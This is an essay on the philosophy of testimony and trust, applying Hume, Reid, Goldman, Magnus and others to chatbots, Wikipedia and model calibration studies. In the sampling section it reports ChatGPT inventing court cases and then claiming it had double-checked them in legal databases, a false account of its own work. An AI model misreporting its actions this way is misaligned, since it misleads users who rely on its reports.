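# Trust in testimony from humans and machines: why encyclopedias can be believed and what carries over to AI systems

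## What it means to believe something because a source says so

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a statement that one party offers as true and another believes because the first one said it. Most knowledge comes this way. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the Moon or searched the archives for the date of a treaty. People believe such things because somebody told them. The epistemology of testimony is the study of when people are right to believe what they are told. For most of its history, the field dealt with human speakers and the books they wrote. Programs that answer questions in fluent prose are a new and awkward case for it.

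Someone who wants to know what year Iceland became a republic might ask a colleague who once lived in Reykjavik, open an encyclopedia, or ask a chatbot. All three will probably give the correct answer, 1944, but the asker relies on quite different things each time. The colleague's answer depends on her memory, her honesty and whoever taught her the date. The encyclopedia's answer depends on people the asker will never meet, such as the writer of the entry, the historians that writer read, and an editor (or, at Wikipedia, volunteers who correct one another's changes). The chatbot's answer depends on a mass of earlier human writing and what a company's training process made of it.

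A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. "Iceland", "republic" and "1944" occur together in many documents, so a model that predicts such documents well will tend to put 1944 in the right place. At this stage the program only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. People write sample answers, people or other programs grade the model's answers, and the training makes the highly graded kinds more likely. When a user types a question, the finished model builds its reply piece by piece, each time picking from the likely continuations. Many chatbots can also run a search first and add the documents they find to the question, so that the reply can draw on them. This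 procedure does not guarantee a true answer. The model can produce an invented date in a sentence as fluent as one with the right date, and people in the field call such an invention a hallucination.

### What counts as testimony

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) applies the word beyond the courtroom, to a friend's news, a newspaper report, a stranger's directions and a doctor's diagnosis. To believe something on testimony, a listener must believe it because the speaker says so. If a colleague croaks that she has lost her voice, a listener who believes her because of the croaking is not relying on her testimony.

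Taking someone's word usually requires the speaker to be competent, meaning they know the matter, and sincere, meaning they say what they believe. Either can fail without the other, as when an honest colleague misremembers or a well-informed salesman lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), an older survey of the field, calls the listener's exposure to both failures the Vulnerability Problem. It isolates the problem with a case in which a stranger with no special expertise utters a single sentence that nobody else confirms and the listener has no practical way to check. The stranger's word alone seems a very weak basis for belief, but the survey answers that listeners have more to go on. For example, lying seldom benefits the speaker, and speakers know that listeners will reject anything wildly implausible, so they have already screened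 most of what they choose to assert.

Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony depends partly on the definition. According to the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Coady's influential 1992 account requires the speaker to have the relevant competence, authority or credentials, and to offer the statement as evidence to people who need it. Lackey (2008) distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires that the speaker reasonably intend to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying it. A chatbot's answer is much more likely to meet the hearer definition than the other two, although someone could still deny that a program performs acts of communication.

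Those who deny that machines can give testimony commonly argue that sincere assertion needs a belief and an intention to communicate it, and that chatbots have neither. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) sets out this view and also quotes Williams and Bayne, who think it likely that the models under advanced chatbots already contain representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Others propose intermediate categories. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) suggests calling chatbots "proto-asserters" and discusses Freiman and Miller's earlier notion of quasi-testimony, which is output that designers have built to resemble testimony and that conforms to a norm much like the one for human testimony.

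Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, borrows a distinction between an informant, whom one can challenge and hold to standards, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. People already treat chatbots like informants when they argue with them, accept their corrections and get annoyed at their evasiveness. This is good evidence about how people treat chatbots but rather weak evidence about what chatbots are, since people also plead with cars. Petruzella limits the claim to treatment. If a language model has no beliefs, it cannot lie in the ordinary sense, and the question of its sincerity does not arise. But its answers can still lean towards whatever its graders happened to like in training, which may be just as bad for the person asking.

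### Hume, Reid and the burden of proof

May the asker believe the colleague if they know nothing about her? The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that belief in testimony rests on experience, as all beliefs about matters of fact do. He saw no necessary connection between a report and the thing reported. People rely on witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Hume attributed this to human nature, since people generally remember things fairly well, are inclined to tell the truth, have some integrity, and feel ashamed when caught in a falsehood. If experience had not shown that people have these qualities, he wrote, nobody would have the least confidence in human testimony.

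The modern descendant of this position is reductionism, which holds that a hearer should believe a source only on independent evidence that the source is reliable. The name comes from the idea that testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a hearer who notes that a speaker is telling them something, recalls that the speaker or people like her have generally been right about such things, infers that the speaker is probably right now, and so accepts the claim. The main argument for requiring such evidence is that, without this requirement, readers would be entitled to believe any source they had no particular reason to doubt, even a random blogger.

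Global reductionism holds that a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Coady objected that nobody has done enough checking to have that evidence. People have personally confirmed only a sliver of what they believe about history or medicine, and asking Bill whether Alice usually tells the truth only raises the same question about Bill. Local reductionism avoids this objection because it requires only evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. But even that may be too much to require, since a traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel seems justified in following the directions, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. Kenyon defends the local form, according to the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by arguing that the situation itself supplies reasons even when the speaker is a stranger.

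Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid argued instead, in a 1764 chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, that nature has planted two matching principles in human beings. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth, which even the greatest liars do a hundred times for every lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others say. His best argument is that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow as they learned who could be relied on, but plainly the opposite happens. He added that if people believed nothing until they had examined it, most of them could not find reasons to believe the "thousandth part" of what they hear.

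Anti-reductionism, which descends from Reid, says that a hearer may believe a source unless there is reason to doubt it. Critics again object that this permits gullibility. In Lackey's example, someone watches aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt or to believe the notebook, and believing it seems rash. Some anti-reductionists don't share that intuition. Elizabeth Fricker has defended a compromise in which adults need positive reasons to believe a source but small children do not. This seems sensible, since Reid's observation about children explains where the habit of belief comes from but does not by itself show that adults are right to keep it.

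Followers of Hume and Reid often agree about whether to believe a human speaker, though for different reasons, but those reasons can lead to different verdicts about a chatbot. Reid's permission to believe rests on two matching instincts, the speaker's to tell the truth and the listener's to trust, and only the listener's is certain to be present when the speaker is a program. A follower of Reid could answer that the model's training text came from people who were mostly telling the truth, so some of their truthfulness passes into the output. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with that answer. It argues that descent from human testimony supports a model's claims only where the corrections people made to one another survive the selection of text and the training. It also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of human practice more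 consistently than the identity of sources, the grounds for doubting them, or the record of where a claim came from. If so, even people who side with Reid about their neighbours would have to test a given model to learn whether it is reliable, which is Hume's method.

### Relying on a source and trusting it

So far, "trust" has loosely meant believing what one hears. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance, and most later writers on the subject have kept the distinction. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's good will, and it leaves the truster open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours were only relying on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust and mere reliance often occur together. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for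 profit to keep poison off the shelves, and also trust the shopkeeper not to want customers harmed.

Trust may not require good will. O'Neill noted that a patient may trust a doctor for professionalism alone and expect no good will. In later accounts by Jones and Faulkner, the trusted person instead treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to come through, and in Hawley's, the trusted person has made a commitment. All these accounts involve an expectation that the other party will honour the dependence, which a rope cannot do. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1996 passage in which Jones wrote that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". This wording allows for trust in a chatbot, but only if the chatbot qualifies as an agent.

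Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks this picture leaves out a form of trust that people direct at objects all the time, which is to rely on something while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it in this sense, because they test it before each step. On ordinary ground, the same person walks without thinking about it. If that ground gives way, they feel shocked and betrayed, a much sharper reaction than their disappointment in the muddy field. Goldberg has suggested that when a phone fails, such feelings are really aimed at the company that made it. Nguyen replies that when a climber relies on an old rope, the manufacturer's intentions don't settle whether it will still hold after years of use. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, also argues that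 people do trust inanimate objects.

Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as a second kind of trust, alongside the kind described by agent-based accounts, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who copies 1944 from a chatbot into a document without a second thought trusts the chatbot in Nguyen's sense, whether or not it is capable of honouring that reliance. Nguyen argues that people with limited time and attention have to take this attitude towards many things. But a run of smooth answers may be enough to produce it, and smoothness is a poor guide to whether the next answer is right.

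### How far a source's word should move a belief

Belief comes in degrees, and there is a standard rule for how much a report should change it. Owen and Sobel in 1987, and Goldman in 1999, used this kind of analysis, known as Bayesian after the theorem behind it, to show how a hearer can get positive reasons for accepting testimony. Write p for the claim in question. Then:

odds on p after the report = odds on p before it × likelihood ratio

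The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source says p if p is true, divided by the probability that it says p if p is false.

A hearer who thinks p is exactly as likely as not starts with odds of one to one. If a source says p 90% of the time when p is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. When that source says p, the odds become nine to one, and the hearer should now be 90% confident. If another source also says p 90% of the time when p is true, but 60% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.5, the odds become three to two, and confidence should rise only to 60%. Out of 200 such claims, half of them true, each source affirms 90 true ones, but the first also affirms 10 false ones and the second 60. True claims therefore make up 90 of the first source's 100 affirmations and 90 of the second's 150.

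Both sources affirm true claims equally often, so a hearer who looked only at true claims could not tell them apart. They differ only in how they respond to false ones. A source that says yes to everything never misses a truth, but its ratio is 1, so its word should not change anyone's belief. Declining to answer need not make a source's word weaker evidence. If a source says p 45% of the time when p is true and 5% when it is false, and otherwise declines to answer, the ratio is still 9, so when it does say p, its word is as strong evidence as the better source's.

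The starting odds matter as well. If p had a 1% chance to begin with, the odds are 1 to 99, and even a report from the better source raises the probability of p to only about 8%. Hume's advice on miracles fits this arithmetic. He told the hearer to ask which is more probable, that the witness deceives or is mistaken, or that the event really happened. In terms of odds, a report makes an event more likely than not only when its likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against the event. Hume accepted that a hearer can therefore be right to doubt a true report. He wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost "reasoned justly", and that it would properly have taken very strong testimony to persuade him.

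The same source can have different likelihood ratios on different subjects. Elizabeth Fricker similarly objected to treating all testimony as one kind, since friends are very reliable about what music they like and much less reliable about politics. The colleague from Reykjavik may be excellent on Icelandic dates and no better than anyone else on medicine. A language model can likewise be reliable about a date that thousands of documents repeat and unreliable about the name of a minor official whom two documents mention. In these terms, the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists is about where the ratio comes from. A reductionist wants evidence for the ratio before the hearer uses it, while an anti-reductionist lets the hearer start with a ratio comfortably above 1 and revise it when something looks wrong.

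The rule treats a lie and an honest mistake alike, since either raises the chance that the source says p when p is false. It therefore applies to a machine as readily as to a witness, and no one has to decide whether the machine believes what it prints. The rule does not explain why a source has its ratio, and a hearer needs some idea of why before applying a ratio from past cases to the next one. The colleague's ratio stays fairly steady from year to year because of memory, honesty and the dislike of looking foolish. A language model's ratio depends on its training, which developers can change with every new version.

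## How readers judge a source, and why the usual signs fail with chatbots

Hardly any readers know the likelihood ratio of the sources they use. They guess it from signs such as a professional manner, a famous name or a correct statement of a fact they already know, and they usually guess well enough to get by. These signs work because people who show them tend to know the subject and tell the truth about it. A chatbot can produce several of them without knowing the subject.

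### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Honest mistakes are the smaller part of the danger. Other people are wrong about as often as the listener is, and they know things the listener doesn't, so the listener might even benefit from relying on their competence blindly. The larger danger is that their interests can differ from the listener's. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better than the truth.

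Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without hesitation, but they keep track of where everyone is heading, usually unconsciously, and pay more attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive.

Some psychologists have argued that people believe first and check afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted from a "false" signal tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to put effort into doubting such statements, because nothing follows from learning that a monishna is not a star. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar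 experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. This suggests that people check less when a claim matters little to them, which is true of many things they look up.

Vigilance towards the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards the listener. People form such judgements quickly. In a 2006 experiment by Willis and Todorov, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as participants with no time limit did (the correlation was 0.73). But quick judgements can be wrong. In studies of lie detection, even trained people do badly at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, and even three-year-olds often lie undetected.

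Vigilance towards the content means comparing the claim with what the listener already believes. Suppose Lucy says that Gil is 22, but the listener believes he is a doctor. Medical training takes many years, so the listener must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant background beliefs to mind.

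These habits start early. Children of sixteen months notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. Children become much more selective at around four. Reid was therefore roughly right that credulity is greatest in small children, though even toddlers are somewhat ready to doubt.

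Readers have little evidence for vigilance towards the source when the source is a chatbot. It has no face, and a reader who wonders whose interests it serves has to consider a company they probably know little about. Readers can be vigilant towards the content, as with any text, but only as far as their own knowledge allows, and people often go to a chatbot because they don't know the subject.

### Choosing between experts

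Alvin Goldman's influential 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, examines how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without first becoming an expert. Much of what the experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that the novice might still have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

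A novice usually can't judge the experts' arguments directly but can watch how they debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A novice who goes by credentials or by agreement among experts is relying on the judgment of other experts, which helps only to the extent that they reached their opinions with some independence.

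Evidence about a source's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Track records may be a novice's best evidence, but checking one seems to require the knowledge that novices lack. Goldman answers that a claim can be hard for novices to check at one time and easy at another. In 2000, ordinary people could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can see that the mechanic's repair worked. A long run of such successes is hard to attribute to luck, particularly when the expert had thousands of possible answers to choose from.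 Once novices have confirmed in this way that a few people are experts, they have some reason to trust others whom those experts train or vouch for.

Goldman admits that this is often impractical, since a juror cannot research the witnesses' past performance. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, recommends giving up the problem altogether, though it agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question for themselves.

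In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis in philosophy, DuVall (2026) applied Goldman's tests to language models, along with several later tests from other philosophers. Skill in answering objections is nearly useless as a sign that a model knows a subject. A human expert who has no good reply will often stay quiet, so a ready reply is some evidence of knowledge, but a language model can produce a reply to almost any objection, whether or not the reply is true. A model can also easily agree with the experts, because its training text contains their consensus. It has no financial interests of its own, but it can pick up biases from its training text, and the company behind it could push its answers to suit the company's interests.

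Track records and expert approval carry over better. Someone can ask a model organic chemistry questions and count the right answers, and a chemist can check the answers for a reader who can't. DuVall cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models outperformed human chemists on certain problems. Such a record covers one model and one subject, so the reader needs a new one when either changes. DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but the standard is low. An expert needs to meet only one of DuVall's eleven criteria to count as minimally credible. In the more ordinary case where a user has only the model's word to go on, DuVall denies that the user is justified in believing it.

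### Five ways to check a claim

Goldman's novice can watch a debate, but someone reading a web page usually has one source and no opponent to compare it with. In *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009), the philosopher P. D. Magnus described five methods that people use in this position: authority, plausible style, plausible content, spot-checking (which Magnus calls "calibration") and sampling. Magnus argued that Wikipedia frustrates all five to some degree. *On trusting chatbots* (2025), also by Magnus, applied the same methods to chatbots and reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

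Relying on authority means believing a claim because of who makes it. Magnus imagines Alice reading an account of a concert by a fan named Bob. She can believe it if she has reason to think that Bob was there and is honest, which she might learn from mutual friends or from his ticket stub. Institutions can have authority too. Someone who read in the *New York Times* that Solzhenitsyn had died could believe it without knowing anything about the reporter, because the paper is usually accurate about that sort of thing.

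By the same reasoning, Magnus argues that Wikipedia's authority suffers from its lack of central control rather than its lack of named authors, because the quality of articles varies too much for them to share one reputation. "Claims in Wikipedia" is a category more like claims made in New York than claims made in the *New York Times*. Articles also change. An astrophysicist whom Magnus trusts sometimes vouches for Wikipedia pages by linking to them, but somebody may have edited the page by the time a reader follows the link. To see how long errors last, Magnus inserted 28 small falsehoods into Wikipedia biographies of philosophers. Other users corrected or flagged 10 of them within 48 hours, and Magnus then removed the rest.

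Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have authority because it has no concern for truth. Magnus also makes a more practical objection that doesn't depend on this claim. A chatbot's reliability changes with the subject, the version and even the wording of the question, so no single figure for it would mean much. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its engineers may have fixed only that answer.

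A reader who trusts a page about high-energy physics because it sounds as if a physicist wrote it is relying on plausible style. With human authors this is reasonable evidence, because people mostly learn to write like physicists while learning physics, though a few pick up the style without the knowledge. Style is weaker evidence on Wikipedia, because volunteers who may know nothing about the subject fix the grammar and formatting, which can remove the clumsiness that would have warned a reader about a careless claim.

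Magnus argues that chatbots break the connection entirely. A model trained on experts' writing can sound like an expert on almost any subject, and its prose sounds much the same whether the content is right or wrong. This is the most convincing of Magnus's five arguments because it doesn't depend on any theory about what a chatbot is, and it fits Goldman's earlier observation about well-coached witnesses.

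Readers also consider how plausible a claim is, mainly so they can reject it if it isn't. If a website says that Idaho potato farmers arranged the death of Princess Diana, a reader should disbelieve it however good the site is otherwise. Plausibility is a weaker reason to believe a claim than implausibility is to reject it, since many falsehoods are plausible. Still, Magnus allows that a plausible claim may be worth believing if someone sincerely asserts it and not much depends on it.

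On Wikipedia, other people have usually checked claims for plausibility before a reader sees them. Magnus supposes that a reader's sense of plausibility accepts every true claim and rejects 95% of false ones. Before any editing, a true claim is then 20 times as likely as a false one to seem plausible (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.05). Now suppose that contributors with the same sense of plausibility have deleted every claim that seemed implausible. All the remaining claims, true and false, will seem plausible to the reader, so the ratio falls to 1 and the reader's own check adds nothing. If nine in ten of the original claims were false, nearly a third of the remaining ones will be false too. The deletions help readers with poor judgement, who might have believed the wild claims, but they also remove obvious errors that would have made readers with good judgement wary.

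Checking whether a claim is plausible still works when a chatbot produces something absurd, but Magnus is concerned with the answers that seem plausible. A human writer can say when they are guessing, whereas a chatbot's expressions of confidence or hesitation, according to Magnus, are unrelated to how well founded its claims are. Chatbots may also share Wikipedia's problem, though Magnus doesn't say so. Training a model to produce likely text filters out many implausible statements, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be believable.

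Readers spot-check a source by testing it on points they already know and, if those are right, believing it on others. This is sensible with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the author's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. The method fails when the points a reader can check are not typical of the rest. Magnus's extreme case is an evil twin who knows everything the reader knows, tells the truth about all of it and may lie about everything else. A milder version can occur on Wikipedia without anyone meaning to deceive. Whatever one reader of the article on black holes knows, many others probably know too, and they will have corrected the mistakes on those points, even if crackpots wrote the rest.

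Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers, several of them by Magnus. The thesis is related to the much better known argument from inductive risk, which holds that scientists deciding whether to accept a hypothesis have to consider how bad it would be to be wrong. ChatGPT replied that it had no information when Magnus asked about the thesis straight away. When Magnus asked about inductive risk first, the answer could be pretty good, but when the next question was how inductive risk related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. One version credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is clearly wrong from the name alone. Other versions named a James, a Rudner and a Douglas, and a reader who had just seen a good answer on inductive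 risk might well have believed them.

In this example the earlier questions also changed the later answer. ChatGPT declined to answer when the question came first, and invented an answer only after questions that a careful reader might have asked as a check. A reader could partly avoid this by checking in one conversation and asking the real question in a new one. But the facts a reader can check are usually well known, and models are less reliable on the obscure facts the reader wants help with. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, describe a similar unevenness in professional work. A model may do impressively on one task and fail on a closely related one, and its users may not notice when they have moved from one to the other.

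Sampling means consulting several sources and believing what most of them agree on. A second doctor probably won't repeat a colleague's careless slip, but will repeat an error that comes from a faulty test they both rely on. Wikipedia makes it hard to count independent sources, because many websites copy from it, sometimes from a version so old that the text no longer looks like a copy. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or asking one several times, is little better than asking once. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and the reply was that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of doing.

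Magnus asks why someone who also consults a range of more traditional sources would consult a chatbot at all. One answer is that a chatbot can help a reader find a claim, even if other sources are needed to confirm it. A reader who has forgotten the name of a treaty may get it from a chatbot in seconds and then look the treaty up elsewhere. In 2009, Magnus recommended using Wikipedia in a similar way, as a pointer to other sources.

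### Models that search and cite

Magnus's examples come from early chatbots. The one about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis worked with ChatGPT 3.5 from its release through the end of 2023, and that version answered from its training alone. Many chatbots now also search the web. DuVall describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose training text ended in August 2025, searches the web when someone asks about later events and links to the page where it found the answer. Magnus's diagnosis suggests that this should help. Magnus thought it a mistake to get citations by asking a program to imitate scholarly writing instead of looking them up in a database, which is roughly what a search does.

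Links help readers most in judging a claim by its source's authority. If an answer links to a report in the *New York Times*, readers can rely on the newspaper's authority, as they can when a friend passes on a news story, provided the newspaper says what the chatbot reports. Claims without a link are no easier to judge than before, unless the reader knows of that model's track record on the subject. Links also help somewhat with sampling, since a single answer may link to several pages by different people. Asking several chatbots helps less, because they may all have found the same page.

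Spot-checking is still unreliable when a model can search, though less so. A model that can find the papers on the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis is less likely to attribute it to Karl Popper. But spot-checking assumes that success on one question predicts success on the next, and a model that searches depends on which pages it finds. There are plenty of good pages on inductive risk. For a thesis that only a handful of papers mention, the model might find one of those papers or a garbled summary, and a reader who had tested it on inductive risk would not know which.

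Magnus's claim about plausible content looks too strong even for 2023. ChatGPT's first reply about the thesis was an admission of ignorance, so its expressions of doubt were sometimes meaningful. DuVall goes further and says language models can qualify their answers when they lack the relevant training. The evidence for this is rather weak, because it comes mainly from GPT-5.2's handling of events after its cut-off date. A model can easily recognise that a question about last week falls outside its training, but it is much harder for it to detect that it has the wrong year for a minor treaty of the 1890s.

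Plausible style remains a poor guide to accuracy. When a chatbot searches the web, its wrong answers read just as well, and links may make them look better. Magnus noticed in 2009 that mistakes on Wikipedia could hide behind "a facade of apparatus", the formatting and hyperlinks that volunteers add, and a row of links under a chatbot's answer can have the same effect. Karnatak and colleagues likewise say that citations are not enough by themselves, because users still need to check whether the source supports the particular claim.

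Wikipedia weakened the old methods of judging a source but gave readers a new one. A suspicious reader can open an article's history, see that someone added an odd sentence yesterday, and disbelieve it. The history is less useful when many contributors believe an urban myth, because their article will show much the same series of small refinements as a sound one. Chatbots have no real equivalent to this history. Each user gets a newly written answer that no other reader has had the chance to correct, and any links that come with it are the closest thing to a public record of how it was produced.

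### Whether belief follows accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on how readers actually judge a chatbot's answers. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, saw questions together with a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions in ten academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw short trivia questions, answered by GPT-4o. People without training in the subject do little better than guessing on the academic questions, so most participants who saw them were in much the same position as Goldman's novice, with only the explanation to go on.

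The researchers compared these estimates with a measure of the model's confidence that users do not normally see. When a model chooses among options A to D, it assigns a probability to each letter, and the researchers used the probability of the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, answers rated at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues looked for a calibration gap, where people's estimates matched the model's accuracy less well than the model's own probabilities did, and a discrimination gap, where people were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

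In one experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' default style and tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. In another, researchers instructed the models to write explanations in three lengths, each with low, medium or high confidence, and 179 participants read them. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length brought no gain in accuracy. The extra length had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have changed anyone's belief.

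In the same experiment, both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, so that a low-confidence answer came with hesitant language. This partly addresses Magnus's complaint about guesses that look like assertions. The models contained usable information about which answers were unreliable, but their default explanations did not convey it.

Some of the participants' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%, but these were not typical questions. The researchers picked 350 multiple-choice questions for each of the two older models and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o, aiming for a spread from low confidence to high. Participants may have known roughly how accurate chatbots usually are and applied that estimate to an unusually hard set. This would not explain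 the discrimination gap, because someone can misjudge a model's overall accuracy and still identify its weaker answers.

All three models are now old, and the participants had no links to follow. Newer models would get more of these questions right, so the overestimation would shrink if people's expectations stayed the same. The finding about length seems more likely to last, because it concerns readers' habits rather than a particular model's accuracy. It also fits two 2024 studies, by Anderl and colleagues and by Metzger and colleagues, which Karnatak and colleagues cite as evidence that users may take fluent and confident presentation as a sign of credibility.

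People can also trust a machine too little. Research on algorithm aversion has found that users reject automated advice after seeing the system make minor errors, even when its advice is better than the alternative. Studies of appropriate reliance therefore usually count how often users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Karnatak and colleagues object that this count leaves out the users' reasons. One user may accept a correct answer after looking at the evidence for it, and another because it sounded confident. Both count as successes, but the second user will probably accept the next confident answer too, whether or not it is correct.

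## Taking responsibility for a claim, and whether a machine can

Readers who judge a source by its style or track record are treating its statements as evidence, much as a doctor takes a rash as a sign of illness. Human speakers can also give their word. When the colleague from Reykjavik says that Iceland became a republic in 1944, she accepts the blame if the date is wrong. Some philosophers think testimony is worth believing because speakers take this responsibility. If they are right, a chatbot's answers lack something important, however accurate they become.

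### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman developed this idea in separate papers in 2005, and philosophers now call it the assurance view. Moran starts from the difference between telling people something and leaving evidence for them to find. Suppose a man leaves muddy boots by the door, and his wife concludes that he has been gardening. If she then learns that he put them there so that she would think so, the boots become much weaker evidence, since anyone can muddy a pair of boots. But a statement is always deliberate, and people don't trust it less for that reason. Moran explains that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a reason to believe it that planted evidence cannot give. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A listener who accepts and ends up with a false belief has a grievance against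 the speaker.

The assurance view has trouble explaining why taking responsibility for a claim should make it likelier to be true. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey imagines that Ben, who thinks he is alone with Kate, tells her that their boss is having an affair with an intern, while Earl eavesdrops. Ben has given his word only to Kate, but Earl seems to have just as good a reason to believe him. A supporter of the view can answer that Kate, unlike Earl, is entitled to complain to Ben if the story is false. That is true, but it concerns what Ben owes Kate, not whether the boss is having an affair. Her right to complain could matter indirectly, if the prospect of complaints makes speakers more careful.

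A chatbot's user is in roughly Earl's position. The people who wrote the training text wrote it for other readers and never gave the user their word about anything. In one respect the user is worse off, because Earl heard Ben's own sentence, while the user gets one that perhaps nobody ever wrote.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build an argument about machines on a related idea from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, to assert something is to undertake to defend it with reasons and to accept what follows from it. Someone who says that an object is wholly copper must also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Actions count as well. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, and shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and running, hasn't grasped what the words mean. The argument then goes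 like this:

1. Asserting a claim is an act, and whoever performs it is responsible for justifying the claim.
2. So only something that others can hold responsible for its acts can assert anything.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its acts.
4. So a machine's outputs are not assertions or testimony, and by themselves they give no reason for belief.
5. So either a person vouches for the outputs or they are worthless as evidence.

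Sparrow and Flenady draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that machines cannot be responsible. They say that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse, and that people rely on faces, voices and bodies to tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences. Nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry. They accept that this reasoning is controversial, but their wider argument needs only the conclusion that machines cannot be moral agents, which most writers on the ethics of AI accept for one reason or another.

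The argument's weak point is the inference from "not an assertion" to "no reason for belief". Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to reliably squawk "That is red!" at red things. He says the parrot works at most like a measuring instrument, but allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. But if squawks and red things reliably go together, the squawk has a likelihood ratio well above 1, which is a reason for belief even though the parrot doesn't understand what it is saying.

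Sparrow and Flenady reply that the person who draws the inference is responsible for it. They also allow people to vouch for a machine without understanding how it works, if they have watched it perform reliably and their peers consider their judgement sound. On this reading, a careful reader who has tested a chatbot on a subject could perhaps vouch for it. The conclusion is then close to ordinary reductionism applied to machines, which holds that nobody should believe a machine without evidence that it is reliable. That seems sensible, but it is a much more modest claim than that the outputs are worthless until somebody answers for them.

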